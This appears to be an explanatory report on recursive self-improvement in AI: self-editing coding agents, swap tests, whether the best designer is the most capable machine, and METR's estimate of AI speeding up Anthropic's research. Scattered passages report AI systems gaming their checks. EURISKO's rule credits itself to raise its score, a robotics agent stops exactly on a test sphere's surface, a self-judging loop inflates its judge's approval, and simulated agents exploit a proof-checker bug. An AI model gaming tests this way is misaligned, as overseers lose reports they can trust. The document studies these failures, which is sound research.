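| Very strong | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different patterns, not to make forecasts. All five runs approach the same ceiling, so the feedback changes when AI reaches each level but not how far it can eventually go. Progress gets harder near the ceiling, and R falls below 1 even in the run with the strongest feedback.

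Improvements that fade can also lead to very different total gains. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the chain ends only about 21 percent above its starting point. When r is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but the doublings never stop, and the software still becomes 1,000 times more efficient in about 30 years.

Conversely, an accelerating process can end at a low level. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a system but not another. The other part becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes, and the spurt ends unless AI starts to improve that part too.

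The limit on how far software could improve is very uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that, once AI can do all AI research, efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits. The low end is a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings. In the example with a first doubling of 12 months, those 20 doublings would take about seven years if r were 1.2 and about 270 years if it were 0.7. So even if a lot of improvement is possible, little of it might happen within a human lifetime.

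Ord expects progress in a fast process to accelerate while AI shortens each round of improvement, continue at a high but steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. It might level off at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, far below the best that any machine could achieve. A faster intelligence explosion would therefore not necessarily end at a higher level than a slower one.

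## Have AI systems that redesign themselves become better designers?

Models of accelerating research assume that better AI is also better at making further improvements. Programs that redesign themselves can test this on a small scale, and the first ones are more than forty years old. One of these, Lenat's EURISKO, rewrote its own rules. It scored each rule for its part in valuable discoveries and used the high-scoring rules more often. Lenat found that one new rule had quickly reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. EURISKO stalled without Lenat to remove such rules.

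### Machines that design parts of other machines

A program that designs something other than itself is easier to build. In neural architecture search, a program proposes layouts for neural networks, trains each one and uses the results to decide what to try next. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published an influential version in 2016. Their system used one network to propose about 12,800 layouts for an image classifier, and adjusted that network according to each classifier's accuracy. The proposing network became a better designer, but through a learning procedure that people had written and that never changed. The classifiers it designed could only label images, so they couldn't design further networks.

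AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, comes closer to a self-improvement loop. It uses Google's Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one calculation in Gemini's own training 23 percent faster, which shortened the training run by 1 percent. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an instant version would have saved no more than that.

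AlphaEvolve therefore helped build the kind of model it runs on. But cheaper training does not make the next Gemini better at proposing changes unless Google spends the savings on making it more capable. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve as using a fixed evaluator, and points out that in most self-improving systems the procedure that makes the changes is also fixed, so it does not improve along with the product.

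### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent can work on its own design more directly, because its scaffold is a program. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system of agents that edit their own scaffolds. It replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests, and works as follows:

1. A control program starts an archive with one simple coding agent.
2. It picks an agent from the archive to be a parent.
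3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement to the parent's code.
4. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
5. The control program tests the child on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it passes this stage.
6. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. The process then returns to step 2.

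The control program picks parents at random, but it favours agents that score well and have few children. Each agent's chance of being picked is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved 50 percent of the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solved 20 percent gets about 0.05, so it is roughly ten times less likely to become a parent. Once the stronger agent has four working children, its own weight drops to 0.1.

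Weak agents therefore have a small chance of producing strong descendants. This mattered in practice because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

The researchers ran 80 rounds with agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the agents on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, and the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. The first agent could only view or replace whole files. Later agents could view selected lines and replace short passages. They could also attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

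The researchers ran versions of the process with parts removed to find out which parts mattered. They also repeated the experiment on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
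| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive was clearly important, because without it one bad edit could spoil everything that followed. Self-editing had a smaller benefit. When the starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system. The remaining 11 points may not all come from better designers, because a full run, which took about two weeks, cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed editor cost about $10,000.

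Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at redesigning itself, because that is a coding task too. One result supports this. In the full system, 51 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the starting agent made every edit. But a designer has to decide what to change as well as write working code, and o1 made most of those decisions, following instructions that people had written.

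The agents also could not change the weights of the model inside them, the rule for choosing parents or the way the archive worked. The researchers thought an agent could in principle rewrite its own training code, but left this for later because training a large model is expensive.

The best scaffold also worked with models that weren't used to develop it. On SWE-bench, it raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. But a scaffold developed on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models on that benchmark by only a little over one percentage point.

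### Higher scores in later agents

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) lists several other self-editing agents with similar or higher reported scores, including the Self-Improving Coding Agent. SWE-bench Verified, which appears in the table, is a version of the benchmark in which people have checked that every task is solvable.

| Agent | Test | Starting score | Best score |
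|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Random subset of SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Up to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 60 Polyglot tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The Mendel Gödel Machine had the highest SWE-bench score of the self-editing agents that Darzi and colleagues listed in October 2026. Its main innovation is how it diagnoses problems. The Darwin version bases each change on one failed attempt at one task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent also compares its attempts at different tasks, or its failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. If an agent fails two tasks in the same way, the cause is more likely to be a general weakness than a peculiarity of one task.

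These comparisons seem to help. Without the comparison between tasks, the Polyglot score was 79.7 percent instead of 93.2, and without the comparison between agents it was 74.6. On SWE-bench, the Mendel version scored five points higher than a related agent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which started from the same scaffold and had the same number of tests and edits. But there were only 60 tasks, so five points is a difference of three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran too few repeats to know how much the results vary.

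The Mendel machine started with a higher score than the Darwin machine ever reached, probably because it used a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A better model can therefore raise scores more than many rounds of scaffold editing. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, in the scaffold developed on Polyglot, it scored 96.9 percent on the full 225-task benchmark.

The gains were useful but much smaller on benchmarks that were not used in the editing. The scaffold developed on Polyglot raised Qwen's score by 42 points on the Polyglot tasks, compared with 10 points on SWE-bench Pro (from 16.7 to 26.7 percent) and 13.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual (from 41.7 to 55.0 percent).

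Darzi and colleagues also found modest gains in their experiments, which they repeated twelve times. Their method tries to predict which edit will help before testing it. On held-out tasks, it raised the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the score rose from 82.3 to 86.6 percent. Before the main search, they had tested 96 edits to collect data for the predictions. The best of these scored 85.1 percent, so most of the gain may not have required a long chain of improvements.

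Editing the scaffold also can't make up for every weakness in the model. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had one model with fixed weights play text-based games through a scaffold, rewrite the scaffold, and rewrite the strategy for making those rewrites. Scores rose by between 15 and 39 percentage points in four of the game environments. They didn't improve in NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game, because the model could rarely do well enough to get useful feedback.

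Zhou also cites evidence that evolving a scaffold may do no better than giving the model more computation when it answers. Extra computation could explain some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain, since some of its improved agents made several attempts at each task. A fairer comparison would give the starting agent the same number of attempts.

### Why a higher score does not show a better designer

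Repeatedly choosing the agent with the highest score can produce an apparent improvement by chance. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates that a system that tests 99 useless changes and accepts each one that beats the best score so far will accept about four of them. Its final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true level.

If 100 agents each have a 50 percent chance of solving each of 60 tasks, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, and the luckiest agent will score about 66 percent on average. Real agents' scores usually vary less by chance, because they almost always solve some tasks and almost always fail others. But luck may still raise the top score noticeably. On Polyglot, the best Darwin agent scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in selecting it and 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, while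 the starting agent scored about 14 percent on both.

Testing the chosen agent on held-out tasks avoids this error. But even a fair coding test measures how well the agent codes, and its success may depend more on the system it inherited than on the skill of the designer that last changed it.

Comparing successive gains has the same problem. If one teacher's pupils gain 20 marks and another's gain 5, the first may be a better teacher, or may have had pupils with more left to learn. Chen and colleagues give an example of two systems that both score zero but are not equally easy to improve.

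| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from system A | Gain of 0.1 | Gain of 0.1, but nobody tries this |
| Starting from system B | Gain of 0.8, but nobody tries this | Gain of 0.8 |

In an ordinary run, the earlier improver works on A and the later one works on B. The later improver appears to be eight times as good, although the two are equally good on either system. A better improver may also produce a smaller gain if its system is already close to the best possible score and has little room to improve. Repeating the run wouldn't solve the problem, because it still wouldn't test the earlier improver on B or the later one on A.

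### The swap test

A swap test fills in the missing boxes. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then compare the successors on held-out tasks. Write g(s, I) for the average gain when improver I works on system s with that budget. The later improver is better for that system if

g(s, I_later) > g(s, I_earlier).

A swap test would give the Darwin Gödel Machine's first and last agents identical copies of a third agent to improve. The version with a fixed editor shows what happened when the editor could not change over a whole run. It is not a swap test, because that run and the run with a changing editor soon had different agents to edit.

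Chen and colleagues searched for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement, to see how often researchers run such tests. They found 114 that described and tested a working system, and 90 of these applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to the system. More than half of the papers in the initial search had appeared since the start of September, so most of this evidence is very new.

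| What the studies reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Tested the final system on tasks never used to choose between versions | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Ran the whole process at least twice and independently tested the results | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Claimed a better improver and made some related comparison | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Claimed a better improver and ran a swap test with equal budgets | 4 of 26 (15%) |

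The first two figures may be too high. An AI assistant did most of the initial classification, and a person independently checked a random sample. Among the studies in that sample that described their systems as recursive self-improvement, 45 percent used properly held-out tasks and 14 percent tested repeated runs. The counts also cover only what researchers reported. A study without a swap test may still have produced a better improver, but readers cannot tell whether it did.

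Three of the four swap tests clearly favoured the later improver, and the other gave mixed results.

| System | What both improvers started with | Result with the earlier improver | Result with the later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer, with GPT-4 | The same simple solutions to five new tasks | 41% average score | 62% average score |
| MetaRSI | Copies of one system | Gain of 4.9 points | Gain of 7.2 points |
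| Sivia | The same drawing skill | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| MASS | The same tasks | Lower score | Higher score |

The oldest of these systems is the *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023). The researchers began with a short program that used a language model to generate several ways to improve a piece of code, tested them and returned the best. They then gave this program its own code to improve. They scored each new version by how well it improved solutions to a problem that involved finding a hidden rule in noisy data.

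With GPT-4, the improved program also did better on all five new tasks. The score rose from 21 to 75 percent on one type of logic puzzle, but by less than 2 points on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. The researchers had picked one of the better versions for this test, so the gains may be larger than usual.

Whether the program got better or worse as it revised itself depended on the ability of the model it used. With the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral models, it got worse. Zelikman and colleagues also point out that a program that is better at improving other code is not necessarily better at improving itself.

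MetaRSI can change its training data, scaffold and weights. A higher-level agent decides which to change first and rewrites the procedures that propose the changes. In the swap test, the rewritten procedures produced a gain 2.3 points larger than the originals did. Tan and colleagues used the same model for every role, so no stronger model proposed the changes.

*Sivia* (2026) reports the clearest difference among the four. The system learns how to make drawings and how to update its drawing skill after mistakes. An earlier and a later version of the updating procedure received the same skill and the same list of problems to fix. The later version had a 9.9-point advantage (95 percent interval, 6.5 to 13.4). Its updated skill produced 47 incorrect relations between things in the drawings, compared with 104 for the earlier version's.

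*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) introduces MASS, a method for open-ended work without a simple right answer. A model designs ways for several copies of itself to share a task, judges the results and trains on records of the work. The retrained model was better than the original at designing these arrangements. But the evidence comes mainly from other models' judgements, and one of those models also wrote the practice tasks. Scores were flat on two benchmarks that checked answers by running code.

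Chen and colleagues found three more tests that used the same starting point but were not reported to have equal budgets. All three favoured the later improver. A separate study of an agent called AIDE² compared an agent that AI had discovered with one that people had designed, and did not claim a better improver. The two agents started from the same system, had three runs each, and finished with scores of 0.780 and 0.782. The researchers called the result inconclusive.

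Some systems have therefore become better designers in the narrow sense that matters here. A self-sustaining chain of improvements requires more, because later improvements may be harder to find. To show that the gains compound, researchers would need a series of swap tests in which each improver beat the previous one by a growing margin, after accounting for all the resources used. The census did not count how many studies had tried this.

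### When the loop stops helping

Many loops improve quickly and then level off or get worse. Chen and colleagues describe a system that trained a model to read electrical recordings of the heart. Over three rounds, the model's error rate on the examples that guided the training fell from 40 to 21 percent. But its average gain on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then to 0.4, and three of the benchmarks got worse in the last round. In another system, which prepares training data, an extra round lowered the score on financial tasks from 66.1 to 58.3.

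Gains may shrink because the system is close to its limit, even if the improver hasn't deteriorated. Scores can also fall, which is common when agents don't stop in time. In one benchmark of AI agents doing research on training data, 78 percent of the searches that continued past their best result finished with a worse one. Keeping old versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, preserves the best result but doesn't improve the next attempt.

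A self-improvement loop can also raise its judge's ratings without improving the work. In one experiment, a model learned from its own judgements of its answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but the share that exactly matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20 percent.

Using a different judge did not fully solve this. Models from other companies accepted many of the same wrong answers, and so did a strict panel of three. Chen and colleagues express the problem as

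measured gain = true gain + λ × increase in the first judge's bias,

where λ (lambda) is how much of that bias the second judge shares. Suppose that answers become no more accurate, but the first judge's pass rate rises by 22 points. A second judge that shares half the bias will report an improvement of 11 points. One that shares none will report no improvement.

Formal proofs and tests that run code are less vulnerable to persuasive wording, which helps explain why so much research on self-improvement concerns programming and mathematics. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 systems and found that 69 percent relied on a check that a machine could perform, such as a test suite or an answer key. They found few or no working self-improvement loops in fields such as history and economics, where experts have to judge the work. A system may therefore become better at designing code without becoming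 better at research that a machine can't score.

Even an automatic test can be wrong. In a robotics study that Chen and colleagues describe, an AI agent changed a robot's skills over 123 rounds. The system accepted a change only if it passed repeats of earlier trials, comparisons in new scenes and a held-out task. Many changes passed, but the robot never succeeded at the task it was supposed to learn.

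One test counted the robot as having reached an object if it was anywhere inside an invisible sphere around the object, and the agent learned to stop the robot exactly on the sphere's surface. The researchers had to keep repairing the tests and the surrounding software, about twice for every change to the robot's skills that the system accepted.

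## Is the best designer of machines also the most capable machine?

A few AI systems have become better at improving other systems, but that doesn't mean they are the most capable systems or will produce the most capable ones. The idea that the best designer is also the most capable machine combines three claims, and each could be true while the other two are false.

| Claim | How it could be true on its own |
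|---|---|
| The best designer is itself the most capable system | One machine beats every rival at design and at everything else. Its successors are no better than it is, and a rival with far more chips later overtakes them all. |
| Its successors will be the most capable systems | A program that can only design builds the best systems in the world. A larger computer running older designs would have done as well, but nobody pays for one. |
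| No other route reaches as far | Only repeated redesign could reach the highest level. But the owners of the best designer shut it down early, and a rival's system stays ahead. |

Neural architecture search already separates the designer from the product. The network that proposed layouts for image classifiers could not label a picture itself.

### An agent's score and its descendants' scores

A system of self-editing agents has to choose which agent to redesign next. The Darwin Gödel Machine favoured agents with high test scores, on the assumption that better coders are also better at redesigning themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by looking at how well agents' descendants performed.

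They call an agent and all its descendants a clade, the biological term for a branch of the tree of life. They then define an agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as

CMP(a) = the expected value of max U(a′), over every agent a′ in the clade of a when the search ends.

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves. CMP is therefore the best score a branch can be expected to reach before the budget runs out.

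An example with invented numbers shows how CMP can differ from an agent's own score. Agent A solves 60 percent of tasks, and its best descendant solves 58 percent. Agent B solves 50 percent, and its best descendant solves 70 percent. A is more capable than B, but a search that always redesigned A would finish with 60 percent, while one that redesigned B would reach 70 percent. The most capable system is B's descendant, which might itself be a poor designer.

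Nobody knows an agent's CMP in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

estimated CMP = tests passed by the clade / all tests taken by the clade.

Suppose A and B have each taken 100 tests, and each agent's descendants have taken 200. If A's descendants passed 110, A's estimate is 170/300, or about 57 percent. If B's descendants passed 130, B's estimate is 180/300, or 60 percent. B is now slightly ahead, despite its lower score on its own tests.

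For each agent, the search draws a random success rate from those that would fit the clade's results, and the agent with the highest draw edits itself. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so its agents can be chosen even if their estimates aren't the highest. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

The search also tests agents on one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It adds a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents.

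To compare this estimate with agents' own scores, the researchers used data from completed searches. They found the best score among each agent's descendants and calculated how strongly it correlated with the measure each method uses to guide its search. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. To keep the comparison fair, they removed the part of the clade that contained the best descendant before calculating the Huxley estimate. The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more tests.

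| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The guides based on an agent's own score accounted for only about 8 to 20 percent of the variation in how well its descendants did. They still had some predictive value, and on SWE-bench the Huxley estimate's unweighted advantage over them was small.

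Noisy scores may explain part of the mismatch. If an agent can solve half of all tasks, its score on 10 random tasks will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. On SWE-bench, the agents used GPT-5 to edit code but the weaker GPT-5 mini for the tests, so the scores did not measure the system that did the designing. A high CMP also does not prove that an agent is a good designer, since its descendants may do well because they inherited code that was easy to improve. A swap test, in which A and B both redesign the same third agent, would separate these explanations.

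### Did the better guide produce better agents?

Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same starting agent and up to 800 tests.

| Method | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
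| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley version solved only two more of the 60 SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin version. The saving in time is clearer, but some of it came from running edits and tests in parallel, which is unrelated to CMP.

A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent. A leading scaffold designed by people, using the same model, solved one fewer of those 207 tasks, for a score of 39.6 percent.

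Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with access to the exact CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that earlier tests don't affect later ones, that proofs use none of the budget and that every self-modification uses one unit of it. An agent working in the world may do damage along the way and can't reset its surroundings after a mistake. No real system can have access to the exact CMP either, because it depends on agents that don't exist yet.

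### Changing only the designer

A more direct way to measure design skill is to vary only the designer. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models improve scaffolds for three task-solving models. The designers all began with the same scaffold, tasks and budget. They could revise reusable instructions and, on one benchmark, prompts and stored memories.

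The models differed widely at solving tasks. With the original scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 74.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen3-235B solved 20.7 percent. But they were nearly equal as designers. The gains from the best and worst designers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any of the three benchmarks.

No model was the best designer on all three benchmarks. Qwen3-235B came first on SWE-bench and last on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools. On SkillsBench, which covers various practical tasks, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced an average gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Opus. In one SkillsBench task, Opus had failed because it did not filter out some of the data. The small model and Opus each wrote instructions that fixed this, with essentially the same steps.

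This is good evidence that the best performer need not be the best designer, but only for a modest kind of design. Inventing a better way to train a model is much harder than writing down a missing step, which may be easy once the failure is visible. The average gains on two of the benchmarks were also below 4 points, which left little room for differences between designers.

A designer's successors may also do badly because they can't use the design, even when it is sound. Qwen3-32B, one of the weakest task-solvers, opened the reusable instructions in only 25 percent of its attempts at SkillsBench, and when it did open them, it usually failed to follow them.

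### What does "most capable" mean when abilities are uneven?

Suppose system X scores 90 in programming and 40 in chemistry, while system Y scores 60 and 80. If both subjects count equally, Y leads by 70 to 65. If programming counts for 70 percent of the total, X leads by 75 to 66. Neither system is more capable overall unless there is an agreed way to weight the subjects.

Such disagreements arise even within one narrow skill. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined eight entries that appeared on two benchmarks for making software run faster. The official rankings differed on which entry was better in 9 of the 28 possible pairs. On one of the benchmarks, the ten tasks with the worst results, out of 498, carried more than half of the weight in the score.

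Genewein and colleagues base their idea of a scale on the formal measure of intelligence that AIXI maximises. In principle, this measure ranks every agent, but nobody can calculate the scores, and weighting the tasks differently could change the ranking. They also point out that a specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks.

If one system is better than every other at everything, no scale is needed to judge it the most capable. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is almost as demanding. A system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, across virtually all kinds of work. But two systems could meet this standard and still have different strengths.

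Uneven ability matters for a chain of designers because the chain improves whatever its test measures. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 8.2 points on the tasks that guided its search and 5.3 on unfamiliar ones, but both sets involved repairing software, so neither result shows whether the agent became better at chemistry.

A test also becomes less useful as systems approach a perfect score. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0 percent on the harder SWE-bench Pro. A chain guided by the easier test could gain at most another 5 points, even if its agents still had much to learn.

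Genewein and colleagues write that designing a practical test for general superhuman ability is an unsolved problem. AI could create new tests automatically, or researchers could judge systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. But scientific breakthroughs are rare, so a designer that relied on them would wait a long time to find out whether a change had helped.

### How improvement can stop at a local best

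A chain can stop improving long before it reaches the best possible design. Suppose an agent scores 60. A new memory system alone would lower its score to 55, and a new planning system alone would lower it to 54, but the two together would raise it to 75. A program that tries one change at a time and accepts only those that raise the score will reject both and stay at 60. The design is a local best, which means that every small change makes it worse even though a much better design exists.

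Some theoretical results leave this problem out. Liu and colleagues, who built the Mendel Gödel Machine, modelled an agent as a list of parts, each either right or wrong, and measured progress by the number of wrong parts. If a task needs k randomly chosen parts to be right, the agent's chance of solving it is

((L − d)/L)^k,

where L is the total number of parts and d is the number that are wrong. With 100 parts, 20 of them wrong, and tasks that need five parts, the chance is about 33 percent. Repairing ten parts raises it to 59 percent. Every repair helps, whatever the state of the other parts, so there is no local best. An edit can still break a part that was right, but a run of successful repairs always leads to the ideal agent. Their proof that comparing several attempts leads to better repairs relies on this model, so it does not show that comparisons would help an agent escape a local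 best.

One solution is to keep designs that currently look worse. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can return to a low-scoring agent if its descendants are doing well. But if a design's benefit appears only after five poor generations, the early results will count against the whole branch, and the search may abandon it. In Zhou's method, the model keeps several different directions open after each round. Before the next round, it chooses an earlier version to build on, predicts what will improve and specifies what result would prove the prediction wrong.

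Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could accept a temporary loss if it could prove that the loss would lead to a larger gain later. Current coding agents can rely only on test results.

A local best also depends on what the designer is allowed to change. Zhou's system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine edit only scaffolds, so either might find the best scaffold for its model and still perform worse than a better model with an ordinary scaffold. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, even with its best designer, the weakest task-solver finished at least 18.6 points behind the strongest task-solver with its worst designer.

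### Routes that do not depend on one designer

Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes to superintelligence besides recursive improvement: more computing power, new methods, and large groups of cooperating systems.

They estimate that each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these multiply effective computing power by roughly 11 each year. Better hardware and higher spending alone multiply it by 3.75, slightly more than better algorithms do. A company can therefore make large gains by buying more and newer chips, without a better AI designer.

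More computing power is not always enough. A chess program that tried every possible sequence of moves would run out of time on any computer, and strong programs succeed by ignoring unpromising moves. Running more copies of a model doesn't make any one copy more intelligent either, though the copies may achieve more together.

New methods are the hardest route to predict. They might include a different kind of neural network or computers that work more like brains. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the possibility that AI trained on human ideas cannot form fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a language model trained only on texts from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, a chain of AI designers might keep recombining known methods until people, or machines that learn directly from experiments, supplied a new idea. But the Newton example is only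 a thought experiment, and the model in it cannot run experiments.

On the third route, many systems of roughly human ability could together outperform any human organisation. The most capable system might then be a group rather than a single machine. Its members could share information much faster than people can, and the AI equivalent of a chief executive could talk to every employee. But AI groups currently gain more from working in parallel than from specialising. The "specialists" are often copies of one model with different instructions, and it is unclear how much they can add to one another's thinking when they are so similar.

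Groups can also spread mistakes. In a simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, an agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick. Some agents reported it and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

### Drexler's AI services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks that AI can improve rapidly without a central self-improving agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a kind of task. AI research also consists of tasks, so services can take over more and more of it. One might propose a design, another prepare the data, a third train the system and a fourth test it. The result could be a superb translation system that plays no part in designing anything.

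Better research services would help produce even better ones, so the process would still be recursive. Drexler accepts that this could lead to an intelligence explosion. But the improvement would happen across a body of technology, and no machine would have to rewrite itself. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), Drexler said that in this picture "agents are not central, they are products". *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* concludes that recursive improvement of AI looks much more inevitable than recursive self-improvement.

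Drexler expects powerful self-modifying agents to become less useful as they become easier to build, because by then AI services could already do what people wanted such agents to do. This depends on how well separate services can work together. One general agent may be more convenient for a job whose parts are hard to separate, such as a long research project in which each result changes the next question.

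Recent AI development only partly fits Drexler's picture. Different systems often share the work. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, GPT-5 edited the agents and GPT-5 mini worked through their test tasks. But both are general-purpose models, and each could have done the other's job. Many systems may contribute to improvement without being as specialised as Drexler imagined.

### Could one designer use every route?

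A good enough designer could use all these routes itself by buying chips, inventing methods and running a laboratory of specialised systems. Genewein and colleagues expect the routes to reinforce one another, since better methods make chips more productive and more chips allow larger groups of systems. If a single designer controlled the whole process, its successors might become the most capable systems whichever route mattered most.

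This reply assumes that skill at design extends to very different kinds of work. That may not be true, since Qwen3-235B went from best designer to worst when the benchmark changed. The designer would also have to recognise progress on every route, including progress that existing tests miss.

The best designer would need resources as well as skill to become the most capable machine. If its methods are three times as efficient as a rival's but the rival has ten times as many chips, the rival still has more than three times as much effective computing power. The designer might eventually earn enough to catch up, provided that someone will sell it the chips, its owners allow the purchase and the rival doesn't copy its methods first.

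The claim also risks becoming true by definition. If "the designer" includes everything it could ever buy, invent or organise, no other route can compete with it. Genewein and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared superintelligence with human experts, because people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one first. They ruled this out by limiting the experts to ten years and the technology of 2010. A fair comparison of designers would also need a fixed budget and a deadline, and under those conditions a mediocre designer with enough chips could win.

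## How much is AI speeding up the building of better AI?

Experiments with self-editing agents are small, and most change only the scaffold. The companies that build leading models can provide evidence about the whole process of building a model, including training new weights. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let outside researchers examine whether AI was speeding up its work.

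The researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

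METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks and is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### Measuring the pace of progress

METR's public estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores from many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that is also common in school and university exams. In a standard form of the method,

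expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so a model doesn't have to take every benchmark. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explanation of the method, Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

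To detect acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then compare the slopes. If scores rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8) |
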